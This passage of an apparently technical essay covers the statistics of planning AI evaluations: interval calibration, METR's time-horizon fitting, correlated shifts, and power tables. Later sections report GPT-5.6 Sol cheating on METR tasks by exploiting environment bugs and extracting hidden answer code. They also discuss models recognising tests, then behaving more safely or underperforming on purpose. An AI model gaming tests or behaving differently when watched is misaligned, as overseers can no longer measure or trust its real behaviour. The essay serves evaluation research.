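The same correction failed for *pass@16*, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. With ten templates, coverage was only 76%. One likely cause is that the pilot contained little information, since 16 attempts at a problem yield a single pass@16 result. Its estimates of the intraclass correlation ranged from 0 to 0.61, depending on which questions were in the pilot. Increasing the pilot from 15 to 24 questions raised coverage to 82%, which is still too low. Qiu advises evaluators to label such intervals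 as uncalibrated.

A prediction can also succeed when the explanation behind it is wrong. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems with no record of shared sources. Qiu sorted them into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, then repeatedly drew 12 groups and used every problem in them. Qiu treated the groups as sources, and the formula predicted that the standard deviation would rise by a factor of 3.14. The measured factor was 2.87. The widened interval had 95% coverage, compared with 58% for the ordinary one.

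The scores varied because some draws contained more hard problems than others, although these figures alone could suggest that the problems share sources and that evaluators should collect more sources. When Qiu kept the mixture of subjects and difficulty levels the same in every draw, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage. The formula fits whenever any grouping explains some of the variance, so evaluators should hold the mixture constant before estimating the correlation within sources. Differences in task difficulty also explain part of the repository effect on SWE-bench. After Qiu removed them, the typical intraclass correlation fell from 0.034 to 0.012.

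### Wrong values

A simulation can differ from reality in four ways that matter for planning. It can use wrong values, leave out a dependence between results, leave out an outcome that occurs in practice, or assume a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use.

Wrong values are the least serious of these problems if they affect only the plan. If models A and B disagree on more tasks than the evaluators expected, the comparison has less power, but the false positive rate stays at 5% because the test estimates the noise from the real data. A wrong value used in the analysis is more serious because it changes the result.

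METR's measure of AI progress had a problem of this kind. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to about 230 tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. METR's code was supposed to find the best-fitting h and β, but it also penalised steep curves. METR (2026) corrected this in March, which cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

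A small change in steepness matters because the most capable models complete most of the tasks, so their time horizons depend on extending the curve beyond most of the data. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at 8 hours if β = 1 and at 9.3 hours if β = 0.9.

METR then tried other reasonable curves, which reduced recent time horizons by up to 35%. In one check, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The original curve was shallow partly because it had to fit a few failures on easy tasks, and removing those failures made it steeper.

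The task lengths are uncertain too. According to METR (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times, and the other 26 have only estimates. To estimate the effect, METR simulated datasets with extra noise in the task lengths, recorded how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset without noise. This suggested that the time horizon for Opus 4.6 should be perhaps 25% to 40% lower, though METR stresses that the method is very uncertain.

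These changes are modest compared with the uncertainty METR already reports. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

### Wrong dependence

If a simulation leaves out a dependence between results, a test can be unreliable even when every average in the simulation is right. Suppose models A and B are equally good, disagree on 18% of tasks, and attempt the same 200 tasks. The standard error of the difference in their scores is 3.0 points. Now suppose something shifts all of a model's results together on the day of the test, perhaps because the provider is running a slightly different version of the model or the evaluators' software happens to suit it. Each model has its own shift, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation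 of 2 points.

The shifts add 2² + 2² = 8 squared points to the variance of the difference, so its real standard deviation is √(9 + 8), or 4.1 points. The analysis doesn't account for the shifts and still uses 3.0 points, so its false positive rate is about 15% instead of 5%.

With 2,000 tasks, the calculated standard error falls to 0.9 points but the real standard deviation falls only to 3.0, and the false positive rate rises to about 53%. Pairing doesn't help because each model has a different shift. This program checks both cases:

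```r
false_positive <- function(n, shock_sd) {
  gap        <- diff(rnorm(2, sd = shock_sd))
  difference <- sample(c(1, -1, 0), n, replace = TRUE,
                       prob = c(0.09 + gap / 2, 0.09 - gap / 2, 0.82))
  t.test(difference)$p.value <= 0.05
}

mean(replicate(10000, false_positive(n = 200,  shock_sd = 0.02)))
mean(replicate(10000, false_positive(n = 2000, shock_sd = 0.02)))
```

An analysis that allowed for the shifts would keep its 5% false positive rate, but its power to detect a real 6-point difference couldn't exceed about 56%, however many tasks the evaluators used. Spreading the tasks over several test days would work better. With 40 tasks on each of five days and new shifts every day, the real standard deviation for 200 tasks falls from 4.1 to 3.3 points. The false positive rate of the ordinary test falls to about 7%, and the evaluators can see how much the difference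 varies from day to day, which they can't do with data from a single day.

### Outcomes that the plan lacks

In most simulated worlds, a model either solves a task or fails it, but real models sometimes cheat instead. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

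The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Score for cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

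Each rule for scoring cheating rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Leaving out the 30 tasks gives 50/70, or 71%, which is right only if the model would have solved them as often as it solved the others. The share of tasks it could solve honestly could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. More tasks would narrow the interval around each score, but the 30-point range would remain.

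Evaluators can add cheating to a simulation as a third outcome, with one probability that the model cheats and another that it could have solved the task honestly. The second probability is hard to estimate because evaluators can't observe what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a rate from one setup may not apply to another.

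### Models that recognise tests

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them which were which. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. These scores don't measure whether models notice tests without being asked, or whether they behave differently when they do.

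The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering models' internal signals of being tested changed how often they complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that a model can act on recognition it never states, so checking only what models say isn't enough.

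If recognition does change behaviour, the result is a bias:

bias = share of tests recognised × (failure rate when recognised − failure rate in real use)

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests in real use, and behaves the same way in tests that it doesn't recognise. It recognises 80% of the tests, and in those it gives harmful answers only 1% of the time. Its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, so the bias is −3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.0% to 2.6% with 1,000 tests, and from about 1.7% to 1.9% with 100,000. Both intervals miss the true 5%, because adding tests doesn't change the share that the model recognises.

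The bias can also reverse a comparison. A second model with the same 5% failure rate that recognises only 40% of tests would have a measured failure rate of 3.4% and look almost twice as dangerous as the first. If newer models are better at recognising tests, measured safety could improve from one model to the next without any change in real safety. In tests of ability, models may instead deliberately do badly, so evaluators can't assume the bias always has the same direction.

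A simulation can show how large the bias would be for any assumed failure rate in real use, but test results alone can't supply that rate. One possible source is the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators rarely have this access to commercial models. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining may be more useful than giving a very precise but wrong estimate of behaviour in real use.

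### Does a simulation only return its assumptions?

These mismatches support the objection that a simulation can't reveal anything about the world because its data are invented. Blair and colleagues admit that declaring a model of the world in advance may seem to beg the question, since the study is supposed to find out what the world is like. They reply that planners can hardly avoid declaring one, because anyone who calculates power has to assume an effect size. Writing the model as a program makes the other assumptions visible too, so readers can change the ones they doubt.

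A simulation can't show that its own assumptions are true, and it adds no new facts about models. It is still useful because people often don't know what their assumptions imply. An evaluator may well accept that tasks from one repository are correlated without realising that ignoring this can raise the false positive rate from 5% to 24%.

Simulation is also better at ruling designs out than at approving them. The comparison of A and B on 200 tasks has only 52% power even with a perfect grader, independent tasks, no cheating and no shared shifts. Real conditions are unlikely to be more favorable, so evaluators can reject the plan without knowing exactly how bad those conditions are. If the same simulation had given 90% power, they would know only that the design has enough power under ideal conditions.

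This argument holds only if the simulation is easier than reality. The simulations for Smith and colleagues' negotiation experiment and Arawjo's small benchmarks were harsher than the real data. Before rejecting a design, evaluators should therefore check whether any of the simulation's assumptions are harsher than reality.

### Checking the simulated world

Before trusting a simulation, evaluators can compare its data with a pilot. A feature they didn't set directly provides a better check than the average score, which they probably set using the pilot. Suppose the simulation treats all tasks as independent, with a 70% success rate, and the pilot has 20 repositories with five tasks each. A simulated model then has a 0.24% chance (0.3^5) of failing all five tasks in a given repository. Two or more such repositories would appear in only about one simulated pilot in 900, so finding two in the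 real pilot would be strong evidence that the tasks aren't independent.

Checking planned figures against a pilot can find only mismatches that affect the pilot. A pilot run on a single day can't reveal a shift shared by all of that day's results, and a model that recognises the main evaluation as a test will probably recognise the pilot as one too.

Predicting held-out results, as Qiu did, is a stricter check if the two sets of data are separate. GSM-Symbolic has up to three templates for each original question. Qiu first split the data by template rather than by question, so most of the pilot's questions also appeared in the held-out data. This overlap did not change the prediction for single attempts, but it raised the apparent coverage for pass@16 with ten templates from 76% to 80%. METR avoided this problem by leaving out whole families of similar tasks when it compared curves. The curve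 that best predicted the missing families had the same steepness for every model, which suggests that the noise from estimating a separate steepness for each model outweighs any gain in accuracy.

If doubt remains, evaluators can report power under several sets of assumptions instead of one. The table does this for the 385-task comparison of A and B, using the normal approximation. Each row changes one assumption, and the analysis accounts for the change.

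| World | Power |
|---|---|
| As planned | 80% |
| The models disagree on 25.5% of tasks, not 18% | 65% |
| The true difference is 4 points, not 6 | 46% |
| The grader gets 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones wrong | 41% |
| The tasks come in sources of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 | 39% |
| Each model has a shared shift with a standard deviation of 2 points | 39% |

This is more honest than reporting 80% alone, and it shows which assumptions are worth testing in a larger pilot. But the planners choose the rows, so the table will still omit any problem they didn't think of.

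Evaluators can correct some wrong values during the evaluation. Suppose that after 200 tasks, A and B have disagreed on 24% of tasks instead of the planned 18%. The formula then requires about 516 tasks for 80% power instead of 385, so the evaluators can extend the test. This barely affects the false positive rate if they look only at the number of disagreements and not at which model is ahead. If the models are equally good, the number of disagreements can't be used to predict which one will score higher by chance. Changing the number of tasks because of the observed difference would be a form of repeated testing and require a stricter threshold.

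Evaluators need spare tasks and money to extend the test. Re-estimating the correlation within sources halfway through is also less reliable, because the estimate uses only half of an already small number of sources. On SWE-bench, however, Qiu found that each system's own correlation explained much of why its scores varied more or less than predicted. Teams can therefore plan with the correlation from earlier systems and calculate the final interval with the new system's own correlation.

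Evaluators need to set rules for handling cheating before they see the results, or they may be tempted to pick the score they prefer. The plan should define cheating, specify who decides doubtful cases, and choose one scoring rule for the main result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process evaluators could copy, in which language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. The simulation should also include mistakes in this process, since an undetected cheat counts as a success.

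METR already had a standard rule when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rule gave a figure of 11.3 hours. But the rule couldn't show how the model would have done on those tasks without cheating. To learn that, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.
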